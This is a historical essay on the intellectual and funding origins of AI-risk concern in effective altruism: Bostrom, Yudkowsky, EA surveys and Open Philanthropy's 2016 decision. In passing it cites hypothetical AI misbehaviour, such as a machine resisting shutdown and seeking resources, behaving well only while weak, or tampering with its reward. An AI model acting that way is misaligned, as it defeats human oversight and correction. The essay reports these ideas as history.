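*Superintelligence* grew out of a book about existential risks in general that Bostrom started writing in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate project. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and circulated an early manuscript there. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

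Bostrom turned to AI in the same years that LessWrong was approaching its peak, which raises the possibility that LessWrong influenced him. Sandberg gives a simpler explanation, that the problem proved deeper than Bostrom had expected and that enhancement had begun to look less important. He doesn't mention LessWrong in this connection. His history is openly an insider's account, so he may have overlooked an outside influence, but elsewhere he acknowledges that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its topics and that some of its associates did "the lion's share of field building".

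The contents of the book are better evidence than the timing. Several of its main arguments had appeared before, mostly in the work of three people. In 1965, I. J. Good had described how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Singularity Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, also began with Good, so both camps drew on the same source for this point.

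In "The Basic AI Drives," published in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would pursue many of the same things. A machine built only to play chess, for example, would resist being switched off and try to get more computing power, because both would help it win more games.

Yudkowsky contributed the most. In 2001 he wrote at length about how to give a machine goals that would stay friendly as it improved itself. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In his 2008 chapter on AI, he warned against assuming that an artificial mind would resemble a human one.

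| Argument in *Superintelligence* | Who had made it before | Bostrom's own earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement could quickly take a machine far beyond people | Good, 1965 | Brief remarks in 1997 |
| A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal | Yudkowsky, 2008 | A 2003 essay about a machine that makes paperclips; a named thesis in 2012 |
| Machines with different goals will seek similar means, such as resources | Omohundro, 2008 | A named thesis in 2012 |
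| A machine can carry out its instructions to the letter with disastrous results | Yudkowsky, 2001 and 2008 | The solar-system calculator of 2002 |
| A machine may behave well only while it is weak | Yudkowsky, 2008, in part | None as explicit |
| The machine could aim at what people would want on reflection | Yudkowsky, 2004 | None as developed |

Bostrom's two best-known theses from this period are a good example of how he worked. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the "orthogonality thesis" and the "instrumental convergence thesis", stated them carefully and argued for them briefly. Neither idea was new. The Singularity Institute's circle was already debating the limits of Omohundro's argument two years earlier, when Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered machines that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. He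 thought such a machine would have less reason to start a conflict, and that its choice would depend on how much it expected to gain from cooperating. Sandberg describes FHI's part modestly, saying that it "formalized" discussions the young AI safety community was already having, and gives these two theses as examples.

Bostrom acknowledged his debts in the book. He cited Yudkowsky's work from 2001 onward, quoted him on how people misjudge the distance between a village idiot and Einstein, and discussed coherent extrapolated volition under Yudkowsky's name. The acknowledgements thank Yudkowsky, Salamon and Tallinn among several dozen people, including Parfit, Peter Singer and Stuart Russell. A much shorter list of people who gave especially detailed comments includes Shulman, Muehlhauser, Ord, Sandberg and Dewey. Gwern's joke that the book was Yudkowsky's work with the serial numbers filed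 off was therefore wrong to imply that Bostrom had hidden the debt.

He was also wrong about a good part of the book. Bostrom compared several routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation and biological enhancement, which FHI had studied for years. He asked how fast the transition might be and whether one project could gain a lasting lead over all the others. He sorted methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals. He organized much of this scattered material himself, and his careful, comprehensive treatment gave academics something they could respond to. But he relied heavily on Yudkowsky for the central problem of giving a machine the right goals.

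All the earlier versions in the table's middle column predate LessWrong, which opened in February 2009. The forum may have improved the book by supplying critics and readers, but Bostrom did not need it for the main arguments.

### How the founders met the idea

Bostrom's ideas could have made up for the absence of LessWrong only if they reached the people who started effective altruism. They reached Toby Ord very early. In the acknowledgements to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord wrote that he thought Bostrom had introduced him to the subject on the day they met, soon after both arrived in Oxford in 2003, three years before Overcoming Bias began. By 2004 they were writing together. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) uses archived web pages to show that Ord was on the staff of FHI by February 2007. He was working there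 when he came up with Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped design its first logo.

Ord's career is the best evidence that concern about existential risk reached effective altruism without LessWrong, but it is also evidence that this concern was not enough to make the cause a priority. Ord had known about existential risk for years when he launched an organization to fight poverty, and he gave talks and wrote papers about the cost-effectiveness of health programs. Like Karnofsky, he heard the argument long before he helped make the cause a priority for other people.

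Jason Matheny connects the two subjects more directly. Ord has credited him with introducing him to the measures that health economists use to compare treatments, which became the basis of Giving What We Can's research. In a 2007 paper, Matheny applied the same kind of arithmetic to human extinction. He considered a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system and assumed that it would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over the coming century. If humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, its future contains 16 quadrillion years of life. Halving the risk would save, on average, half a millionth of that, or 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 per year of life, far less than nearly all health programs cost.

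Matheny chose asteroids because scientists can estimate how often large ones hit Earth. There was no comparable record for AI, so he could not have produced an equally solid figure for it. But he had shown that comparing charities by cost per year of life could lead someone to work on preventing extinction. He reached that conclusion through public health and Bostrom's papers, before LessWrong existed.

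Carl Shulman took the further step to AI the same year, in a post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia. After years of study, he had concluded that an AI with badly specified goals was the largest existential risk. He was learning about the technology and trying to earn more so that he could give most of a large income to work on the problem. He compared the stakes with those of vaccine research and the Green Revolution, and argued that utilitarians should look into AI even if they thought it had little chance of arriving soon. Shulman was making an effective altruist's case for AI risk, and planning to earn money to give away, before the movement had a name.

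Shulman referred readers who wanted to know more to Yudkowsky's two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which was about to be published. An early utilitarian argument for working on AI therefore depended on Yudkowsky for its content, although the book came from Oxford.

Matheny replied under the post that he was inclined to agree, but asked for a more rigorous discussion. He had read Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and some of his other essays, but when he forwarded them to people, "their informality fails to impress". Shulman asked whether he had read Bostrom's work on the subject, and also mentioned Kurzweil. So seven years before *Superintelligence*, people who already believed in the problem were looking for someone to explain it in Bostrom's more formal style.

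William MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, came later. He met Ord in 2009, and they talked for five hours about the duty to give. The earliest statement of his on existential risk that Gleiberman cites is a 2010 post on Felicifia. In June 2012 he wrote there that new effective altruists tended to begin with poverty or animal suffering, and that the arguments about existential risk then often convinced them. Late that year he also answered questions on LessWrong about donations to his organizations.

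By 2010, MacAskill could have heard about existential risk from Ord, Bostrom or LessWrong, so we cannot tell from these statements where his interest came from. His description of how other people's priorities changed is more useful. If new members were regularly shifting their focus from poverty to existential risk by 2012, they must have encountered the arguments somewhere, and LessWrong was then one of the busiest places to find them. MacAskill himself seems to have made this shift slowly. He later wrote that the idea of helping unknown future people had at first left him cold.

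Oxford also played a part in Nick Beckstead's career. In 2010 he and two other philosophers started the first American chapter of Giving What We Can at Rutgers University. That year he also pressed Karnofsky about existential risk on GiveWell's blog. By 2011 he was writing his doctoral thesis on the subject, and an extract won an essay competition FHI announced that November. He finished the thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in 2013.

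Beckstead argued that what matters most, in expectation, is how our actions affect the general course of civilization over the coming millions or billions of years. He defended this against the views that we have no reason to create additional happy people and that people in the distant future matter less than people alive today. He was also interested in changes short of extinction that might make the future somewhat better or worse. His arguments are moral philosophy and build on Parfit and "Astronomical Waste". A person could accept all of them and still work on pandemics instead of AI.

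### Whether poverty was only the public face

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks these careers reflect a deliberate strategy. She argues that effective altruism has always addressed two audiences, talking to the public about malaria nets while its leaders and most committed members pursued the transhumanist agenda of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others, which centered on AI safety. Phrases such as "doing good" could refer to either. In her account, the founders saw work on poverty as a first step toward converting recruits to AI and existential risk.

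She followed the movement online for four years and based the paper on 4,836 documents, including 849 items from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. She did no interviews, because she expected members to be less candid with her than with each other. The documents show that the founders were thinking about existential risk well before 2012. Ord's acknowledgement and MacAskill's description of new members are hard to explain otherwise, and by May 2012 the 80,000 Hours website had a page presenting FHI as a cause.

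Some of her other citations support less than she suggests. She cites a 2004 paper by Bostrom and Ord to show that Ord was already working with Bostrom, but the paper is about whether people oppose human enhancement merely because they prefer things as they are. It has nothing to do with extinction or AI. This matters little to Gleiberman, who treats enhancement, life extension, space settlement and AI safety as parts of one agenda, but it means the paper doesn't show when Ord began to care about AI in particular.

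Her most striking quotations about using work on poverty to win credibility are also late, coming mostly from 2016 to 2022, when AI was already a major priority, and from members other than the founders. Statements made in 2019 defending donations to malaria charities as good for the movement's reputation do not show what Ord intended in 2009.

The founders did not hide their interest very well, either. MacAskill posted on public forums. In 2013 Beckstead and a fellow effective altruist, Matt Wage, wrote an essay with Peter Singer on preventing human extinction. Singer ended *The Most Good You Can Do*, his popular 2015 book on effective altruism, with a chapter that covered Bostrom's argument and MIRI's. Gleiberman thinks, perhaps rightly, that Singer saw these ideas as a thought experiment and did not realize his allies meant them seriously, but Singer still presented them to a large audience.

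The other reply is that early effective altruists really did spend most of their effort on poverty, and it would be odd to do so much research and give away so much money merely as a disguise. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which discusses a book of essays critical of the movement, traces its beginnings to GiveWell and Giving What We Can, and notes that both concentrated on people who are alive now. In 2011 members of Giving What We Can pledged at least a tenth of their income specifically to fight poverty in developing countries. MacAskill has said that the organization went on to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for bed nets, deworming and other causes. In one of the movement's early papers, Ord argued that health programs differ so much in cost-effectiveness that a careless choice can waste 99 percent of the possible benefit.

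The evidence suggests that several founders found existential risk convincing, or at least interesting, while they were building organizations around poverty, where the research was better and donors had somewhere to give. They seem to have talked about poverty more because it was easier to explain and because they were working on it.

Even on this milder reading, Gleiberman's findings show that effective altruism did not need LessWrong's readers to introduce existential risk, since one of its founders had the idea before he founded anything. But they do not show that Oxford was independent of LessWrong. She attributes the agenda to Bostrom and Yudkowsky together, and says that the movement grew out of online communities that included LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and Felicifia. Her argument supports a shared transhumanist origin more than a separate Oxford one.

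### How much of Oxford's contribution would survive

If LessWrong had never opened, Oxford would have lost very little. Bostrom's early papers, his meeting with Ord, Yudkowsky's most important texts and Shulman's post all predate it. Bostrom would have lost some useful, detailed comments on his book from Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's director after two years in which it had attracted people mainly through the forum. But the book is unlikely to have failed without his comments.

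If neither blog had found a following and the Singularity Institute had stayed obscure, Oxford would probably still have made most of its contribution. Bostrom and Yudkowsky already knew each other from the Extropians, and Yudkowsky had published his long text on friendly AI in 2001, so Bostrom would presumably still have asked him for a chapter. FHI would also have kept most of its income. Sandberg reports that from 2005 to 2016 about 60 percent of it came from the Oxford Martin School, 20 percent from the insurer Amlin and 20 percent from private donors, some of whom may have had no connection to the rationalists.

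Without LessWrong, the institute would have found it harder to recruit. When it hired Dewey in 2012, he had recently published a paper, as a researcher for the Singularity Institute, on how machines could learn values. Shulman and Salamon had worked there too. Bostrom would have had fewer colleagues to test his arguments on, and Open Philanthropy would have had fewer specialists to hire. Oxford could still have attracted clever philosophers and mathematicians, as it did with Ord and Beckstead, but it would have had to teach most of them about AI from the beginning. The book might well have appeared a year or two late.

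Private donors may also have mattered more than their share of the budget suggests. In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, someone from FHI complained that a shortage of unrestricted gifts forced the institute to seek academic grants and do less relevant work to satisfy them. Amlin's share of the budget paid for research on insurance models. If the community's disappearance had reduced private giving, Bostrom's colleagues would have had less time for AI, even if FHI's total income had hardly changed.

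Without Yudkowsky's work, much less of the case for prioritizing AI risk would remain. Bostrom would still have had Good's intelligence explosion, his own estimates of computing power and probably Omohundro's argument, though Omohundro had presented an early version of his ideas at the Singularity Institute's 2007 summit. Bostrom would have lacked the most developed account of why it is hard to give a machine good goals, and the person who cared most about the problem. His example of the solar-system calculator suggests that he was quite capable of working on it himself, but before 2009 he had many other interests and had written about it only briefly.

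Even without Yudkowsky, effective altruists in Oxford would probably have taken up the risk of human extinction, perhaps with more attention to pandemics. Parfit's argument, "Astronomical Waste", Ord's conversations with Bostrom and Matheny's calculation did not depend on him. Bostrom might have finished the book he began in 2009, with AI as one of its chapters.

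## Surveys of how people came to AI risk

Karnofsky, Bostrom and Ord left a fairly full record of how they came to think about AI, but most effective altruists left none, so surveys are the best evidence about them. The views of this wider group matter because it included many of the people Open Philanthropy needed to hire and fund.

### LessWrong as a way into the movement

In May 2014 two groups of effective altruists, .impact and Charity Science, launched the first large survey of the movement. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analyzed the answers of 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. Of these, 255 (31 percent) had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, the most common source, followed by friends (119) and Giving What We Can (82).

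Nobody had a list of all effective altruists, so the team could not draw a random sample. It advertised the survey wherever it expected to find them, including on LessWrong and on the mailing lists of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism did not distribute the survey. It may therefore have overrepresented LessWrong readers, as Hurford and colleagues warned.

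But 80,000 Hours also surveyed its own members, and they named LessWrong second most often, after the Centre for Effective Altruism, as the place where they had learned of effective altruism. Since 80,000 Hours belonged to the Oxford side of the movement, its members' answers are a better test of LessWrong's influence than those of people who responded to an advertisement on LessWrong.

In LessWrong's 2013 survey, 432 readers called themselves effective altruists, 35 percent of those who answered the question. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated soon afterwards that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists, so this survey alone may have reached a fifth to two-fifths of them. Many of the 432 were probably only loosely attached to effective altruism, since the median donation among those who were not students was $50.

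Most of GiveWell's donors had found it through sources other than LessWrong. They named Peter Singer most often, followed by word of mouth, internet searches, online media and print. Without LessWrong, effective altruism would have lost many of its self-described members but probably few of the donors who paid for malaria nets.

LessWrong's share fell in later surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | First heard through LessWrong | Most common source |
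|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | 31% | LessWrong |
| 2015 | 2,352 | 20% | LessWrong |
| 2018 | 2,593 | 12% | Personal contact (16%) |
| 2019 | 2,513 | 9.6% | Personal contact (14%) |

The 2015 survey is the closest in time to Open Philanthropy's decision, because .impact released it that November, six months before Karnofsky's announcement. A fifth of respondents skipped the question about first contact, and about a quarter of those who answered it named LessWrong. In 2015, roughly 470 respondents had come through the forum, compared with 255 the year before and about 310 in 2018. People who had come through LessWrong were therefore still a large part of the movement when Open Philanthropy chose AI.

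By then, new members were starting to come from elsewhere. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford, who analyzed the 2017 survey, found that LessWrong had been one of the three main sources of new members from 2009 to 2015 but dropped out of the top five in 2016. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* reports that the number of people it brought in fell, as well as its share. The blog Slate Star Codex became a more important source around the same time. Its author, Scott Alexander, had been one of LessWrong's most popular writers, and Rethink Priorities suggested that some of these newcomers came from the "rationalist diaspora", people who had moved from the forum to other sites. The figures for LessWrong therefore understate how many people the wider rationalist community was recruiting.

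80,000 Hours grew fastest as a source of first contact with effective altruism, from 9 percent of people who joined in 2016 to 25 percent of those who joined in 2018. In *EA Survey 2022*, which covers members regardless of when they joined, personal contact was the most common source at 22.6 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 13.5 percent. Among the newest members in the 2024 survey, about a quarter had again come through 80,000 Hours. Effective altruism could therefore recruit plenty of people today without LessWrong. These figures are weaker evidence that it could have done so in 2016, when 80,000 Hours was still a fairly small source.

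All these figures depend on memory. A few respondents to one survey said they first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before that organization existed. The movement had no name in 2009, so anyone who remembers hearing of it then must mean its ideas or its people. These mistakes are too rare to change the ranking much. A more serious problem, which Mulcahy and colleagues pointed out, is that people who heard of the movement from two places within a few months may not know which came first.

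### Whether LessWrong's recruits cared more about AI

The 2014 survey suggests that people who came to effective altruism through LessWrong had nearly the same priorities as the rest of the movement. If so, removing them would have made the movement smaller without changing which causes it prioritized.

The survey let people support as many causes as they liked. Global poverty had the most supporters, with 579, while 332 people (41 percent) supported work on AI risk. The Against Malaria Foundation had the most donors, with 211, followed by two other poverty charities with 114 and 101, and then MIRI with 77. So MIRI had a substantial following among effective altruists two years after Karnofsky declined to recommend it.

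Hurford and colleagues compared people according to the link they had followed to the survey.

| Link to the survey | Respondents | Supported existential risk | Supported poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 288 | 45.5% | 65.6% |
| Effective altruism Facebook group | 165 | 40.0% | 75.8% |
| Personal message from the survey team | 121 | 33.9% | 71.1% |

Respondents from LessWrong were somewhat more supportive of work on existential risk, but most of them supported work on poverty too. The difference in support for existential risk is highly statistically significant according to the report's table but not significant according to its discussion. A standard chi-squared test on these three groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.085, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about one time in 12 if the groups held the same views.

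The links also don't reliably show where people came from. Fewer than half of those who used the LessWrong link said they had found the survey through LessWrong, perhaps because a friend had sent them the link. If the groups were mixed, the comparison would understate the difference between LessWrong's readers and other effective altruists.

In 2015 .impact tried to address the sampling problem by releasing the survey first to the Facebook group, with strict instructions not to share it, and later to everyone else. It found no statistically significant difference between the groups in their main cause. But a survey can miss a real difference, especially when only a small minority choose a particular cause.

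By 2018, people who had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong made up 12 percent of the whole sample but 26 percent of those who supported AI. They were therefore about 2.6 times as likely as other respondents to support AI.

Rethink Priorities also found much more support for AI among people who were members of LessWrong in 2018, whatever had first brought them to effective altruism. Gender could explain some of this difference, because LessWrong's readers were mostly men, and 22.6 percent of men chose AI as the top priority, compared with 9.3 percent of women. But LessWrong membership still predicted support for AI in a statistical model that accounted for gender, diet and other characteristics. The model explained no more than 17 percent of the variation between people, and it could not show whether membership led people to support AI or concern about AI led them to join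 LessWrong.

People who had become involved through 80,000 Hours or a personal contact were also more likely to put AI first, while those who had come through Giving What We Can were less likely to. Both organizations started in Oxford, so belonging to the Oxford side of the movement did not by itself lead people to AI. Their priorities apparently depended on what the organization told them. By 2018, 80,000 Hours could direct people to a field in which Open Philanthropy was already funding jobs.

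### Removing LessWrong's recruits

The 2014 survey allows a rough estimate of how much support for AI as a cause would remain without the 255 people who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. It does not report how many of them supported AI, so the nearest substitute is the 45.5 percent support for existential risk among people who used the LessWrong link.

AI supporters removed: 255 × 0.455 ≈ 116

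AI supporters remaining: 332 − 116 = 216

All respondents remaining: 813 − 255 = 558

Support for AI among them: 216 ÷ 558 ≈ 39 percent

Support falls only from 41 to 39 percent, but the number of supporters falls by more than a third, from 332 to 216. The percentage matters more for the movement's average opinion, while the number of supporters matters more to a funder trying to find researchers and staff in a very small field.

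The borrowed figure of 45.5 percent may well be too low. But even if all 255 of LessWrong's recruits had supported AI as a cause, 77 of the other 558 people (14 percent) would have supported it without having entered effective altruism through LessWrong.

The effect of removing LessWrong's recruits can be calculated from the 2018 figures alone. They made up 12 percent of respondents and 26 percent of those who supported AI as a cause, so the rate of support among the remaining respondents was 74/88, or 84 percent, of the rate in the whole sample. If 20 percent of the whole sample had supported AI, about 17 percent of the remainder would have. LessWrong's recruits were much more likely to support AI than other respondents, but by 2018 there were too few of them for their removal to change the overall rate very much.

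Neither calculation gives a minimum for what support would have been without LessWrong. Some of the 255 would have found effective altruism another way. A student who read LessWrong in 2011 might have gone to a talk by Toby Ord in 2012, or come across Bostrom's book in 2014, and ended up with the same opinion about AI.

The results are not a maximum either, because LessWrong also influenced people who had first heard of effective altruism elsewhere. In the 2014 survey, 316 respondents named LessWrong as a group that had helped them become more involved. Only 255 had first heard of the movement there, so at least 61 had heard of it elsewhere first and then become more involved through LessWrong. The calculation leaves all of them in. It also leaves in people who may never have visited LessWrong but learned about AI from a friend who read it.

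Respondents who answered the question about becoming more involved named an average of 2.2 of the nine groups it listed. GiveWell had 267 mentions, personal contacts 237 and Giving What We Can 180. Someone who named both LessWrong and GiveWell might have become just as involved with only one of them, or might have needed both, and the survey doesn't show which.

Many people also switched causes after they joined. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 57 percent of those who had switched had moved away from global poverty, and 54 percent had moved to the long-term future, which includes AI. The people they met after joining may have influenced their choice of cause more than where they first heard of effective altruism.

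Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, based on the 2020 survey, found that 38 percent of the least engaged respondents gave their highest rating to a cause concerned with the long-term future, compared with 58 percent of the most engaged. People may come to care about AI as they spend time with other effective altruists, or those who prefer other causes may drift away and stop answering surveys. The survey team could follow the average respondent through only 1.3 surveys, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

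If persuasion inside the movement explains most of the pattern, LessWrong's early recruits may have had a lasting effect by persuading newcomers. Founder effects would then apply to members as well as leaders. But newcomers also talked to people from FHI and 80,000 Hours, and the surveys did not include a question about who had persuaded them about AI.

### The people Open Philanthropy wanted to hear from

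Open Philanthropy ran its own survey in 2020 of a much narrower group, a selection of people who were doing or interested in doing longtermist work, meaning work to improve the long-run future. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, managed the project, according to the survey's *Introduction & Takeaways*. The survey asked how respondents had first come across effective altruism or related ideas and what had since helped or hindered them in having a positive impact.

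These respondents are closer than the average member to the people a funder of AI safety needs. The EA Survey of the same year took about 20 minutes, while Open Philanthropy guessed that the typical respondent spent about three hours on its questionnaire, often in several sittings. The extra time let people describe a series of influences instead of picking one from a list.

The survey's design also makes it harder to judge LessWrong's role. The survey team took advice from leaders of organizations it was asking about, including MIRI and CFAR on the rationalist side and FHI, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism on the Oxford side. This choice suggests that Open Philanthropy considered both groups important sources of people, but the advisers may also have steered the questionnaire toward the kinds of help their organizations offer.

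The sample seems to have favored people who had been involved for some time. About 2 percent of respondents mentioned a podcast as their introduction, compared with about 7 percent in the EA Survey, and podcasts had only recently begun to bring in many people. This is an advantage for studying LessWrong, because only people who joined before 2016 could have affected that year's commitment.

The most serious difficulty is that the survey reached only people who had entered the field or come close to it. If most of them had read Yudkowsky's essays, that would show that the essays were a common way into longtermist work, but not how many other people would have filled the same jobs if the essays had never appeared. Those other people were not working in the field, so they did not receive the questionnaire.

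### Members' opinions and the 2016 decision

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have been following most effective altruists when it made AI a priority. In the November 2015 survey by .impact, 37 percent of respondents chose poverty as the top priority. Research into how to compare causes came second with 9.4 percent, so AI risk got at most that. The 41 percent who supported AI in 2014 could also support every other cause.

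Most of these members were also new. Dan Keys, a reader, pointed out that 37 percent of respondents first became involved in 2015 and another 24 percent in 2014. Karnofsky began investigating AI in January 2014, so more than half of respondents joined at about the same time or later.

Poverty was still the most popular single cause in 2018, two years after the announcement. In 2019, when the survey asked people to choose among four broad causes, 40 percent chose the long-term future and 32 percent chose poverty. Part of this change came from the wording of the question, which grouped AI with pandemics, nuclear war and other risks. But average ratings of AI also rose from one survey to the next, while ratings of poverty fell.

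Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, therefore committed to AI before most members ranked the cause first. Some members may have followed it, because its grants created jobs in AI safety and people who trusted GiveWell took Open Philanthropy's judgment seriously. If so, the later surveys are a poor guide to what caused the 2016 decision.

People who came through LessWrong could still have affected the decision without being a majority. A few dozen advisers, staff and grantees would have been enough, and a survey of 2,352 members could easily miss them.

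## Funding records: who paid, on whose advice, and how much

LessWrong could have influenced Open Philanthropy through a few dozen people, too few to visibly change the results of any survey. Many of them are named in the budgets, grants and reports of the period.

### Who paid before 2016

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014 and slightly more in 2013, when it received a single donation of about $525,000. FHI had an annual budget of about $1 million. Karnofsky and his colleagues gathered these figures for their first investigation. They also listed CSER, FLI and a Stanford study of AI, which were all too new to have published budgets. The field ran on little more than $2 million a year and depended heavily on a few rich people, who had become interested in it in different ways.

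James Martin's gift is the easiest to separate from LessWrong. He had written about the future of technology for decades, and he gave Oxford the money before Overcoming Bias existed. He wanted a school to study many of the century's large problems, and it was Bostrom who used part of the money to think about AI.

Peter Thiel supported Yudkowsky's institute before either blog began, offering $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations. The $250,000 he gave in the year before GiveWell's 2011 interview made up between a third and a half of the institute's income. Yudkowsky didn't need a large readership to interest Thiel, so Thiel might have given something even if the community had never formed.

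Yudkowsky influenced Jaan Tallinn more than any other donor. Tallinn has said in interviews that Yudkowsky's essays made him worry about AI, and that he then arranged to meet Yudkowsky. He became a major donor to MIRI and later co-founded CSER and FLI. Tallinn would probably have spent his money on something else without Yudkowsky's work. He might still have found the essays if the LessWrong community hadn't existed, but fewer people would have been sharing them.

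Elon Musk's $10 million donation to FLI in 2015 would have funded MIRI and FHI together for more than four years. He had recommended *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014, so Bostrom clearly influenced him. He had also invested in DeepMind, partly, he said, to keep an eye on what was happening in AI. DeepMind's founders had met Thiel, their first major backer, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, so even this investment has a link to Yudkowsky's circle. But Musk could have read Bostrom's book and talked to the heads of AI companies in any history where the book and the companies existed. His case is the best evidence from these years that a very rich person could take up AI risk without the community. He would still have needed a group to fund, and Tallinn had helped to found the one he chose.

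### The first investigation

Karnofsky's team published its findings on AI in August 2015, 19 months after it started work. Early in 2014 it had interviewed three senior computer scientists: Stuart Russell, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State. It also talked often with two younger researchers, Dario Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt.

The team explained that GiveWell's staff had been discussing AI with MIRI for years, partly because GiveWell's audience was so interested in MIRI. This is the closest the organization came to saying that readers had put the subject on its agenda. The team also credited two of the main arguments to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who as far as it knew had made them first. One was that people dominate other animals because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines might come to dominate people. The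 other was that small gains in intelligence may have enormous effects, because evolution had relatively little time to improve on our ancestors' brains and still produced a species that transformed the planet. The team recommended a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky for a fuller treatment.

Other parts of the investigation came from elsewhere. Amodei suggested that AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers or automate much of a country's military planning, and that this might be among the most serious and least studied dangers. The team thought MIRI and FHI had paid little attention to this danger. Amodei and Steinhardt also proposed research that ordinary machine learning specialists could do, such as building systems that recognize when they are likely to be wrong or that keep working when conditions change. MIRI's research relied much more on formal logic and philosophy.

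Karnofsky's colleagues looked hard for a good argument that the risks were not worth preparing for, and were mostly unconvinced by the ones they found. They reasoned less carefully about FLI's open letter. They did not know whether its distinguished signatories really believed that people might lose control of advanced AI. If the signatories did, the team saw that as a reason to take the danger more seriously. If the signatories had not thought about it, the team found that worrying too, because the people best placed to examine the problem were neglecting it. But neglect is a reason to fund research only if the danger is real. Since the team would have counted either possibility in favor of the cause, the letter gave Open Philanthropy little evidence about the danger itself.

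### The first grant

Early in 2015, FLI invited research proposals to be funded with Musk's money. Applicants submitted about 300, requesting nearly $100 million in total, roughly ten times what Musk had given. Open Philanthropy added about $1 million. Karnofsky later wrote that a panel of experts had reviewed the applications, and that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners.

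Many strong academics applied to FLI's 2015 grant competition, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason for optimism that did not come from LessWrong. It showed that a funder with enough money could find people to pay outside MIRI and FHI. Some applicants may have been more interested in the grants than in AI risk, but even they could do useful work. However, Open Philanthropy learned this by joining a program that others had set up. Without FLI, it could have run its own competition, though probably not in 2015, and it might have struggled to attract as much attention without Musk's name.

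### The case on three criteria

By May 2016 Karnofsky thought AI risk met all three of Open Philanthropy's criteria. He compared its importance with that of American policy reform, where the best outcomes he had considered might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought AI stood out even if it had only a 10 percent chance of causing a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within 20 years, because such a change would matter so much more.

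Karnofsky's rough impression was that people would take precautions and that the overall probability of a catastrophic accident was not high. Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. Karnofsky had taken up the community's question about AI risk, and although his answer was milder, he considered it enough reason to act.

He cited more than a shortage of money as evidence that AI risk was neglected. Few people at the organizations working on it had substantial experience in mainstream AI research, and university departments gave their researchers little incentive to take it up. A funder with no ties to effective altruism could have noticed the same gap by asking a few professors what their colleagues worked on.

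Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind about it. First, if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, today's methods were more likely to still matter. Second, he had heard about technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper that explained several such problems in machine-learning terms. Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another young researcher, were among its authors. Karnofsky had been taking their advice for months, so the paper was a fuller account of his advisers' views, not an independent check on them.

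In the two months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy sought outside checks by asking 35 AI researchers it did not know well for a conversation, and 25 of them agreed. It made a particular effort to find skeptics. Most of the researchers it spoke to had spent little time on the risks. They were generally supportive, and Karnofsky met fewer strong skeptics than he expected. But a few well-known researchers who might have been very skeptical refused to talk, and people are often polite to a foundation that may soon fund their field. The conversations made Karnofsky only slightly more confident.

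### The 20-year estimate

Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes even without a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but a lower priority. The estimate therefore matters for the size of the commitment, and he explained at length where he got it.

He began by making "transformative AI" more precise. Any one of three things would count:

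- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology as important as those behind the industrial revolution
- AI that could do most of the world's existing jobs, or jobs earning more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people
- AI used directly for something like surveillance or weapons, with effects on the same scale

None of these requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, like Bostrom's superintelligence. Karnofsky could accept the estimate without accepting Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's views on how AI would develop.

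Karnofsky next considered surveys of experts. The most useful one, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10 percent chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Even this evidence came partly from FHI, but Karnofsky put little weight on it because he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought.

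He relied much more on recent progress in deep learning. In a standard test of image recognition, a program gives five guesses for each picture and fails if none is right. The best program failed on 28.2 percent of pictures in 2010 and 3.6 percent in 2015, while a trained person failed on 5.1 percent. Speech recognition had improved similarly. The same general method was succeeding at very different tasks, which suggested that a small number of further breakthroughs might take AI a long way. Progress would be much slower if each human ability needed its own program.

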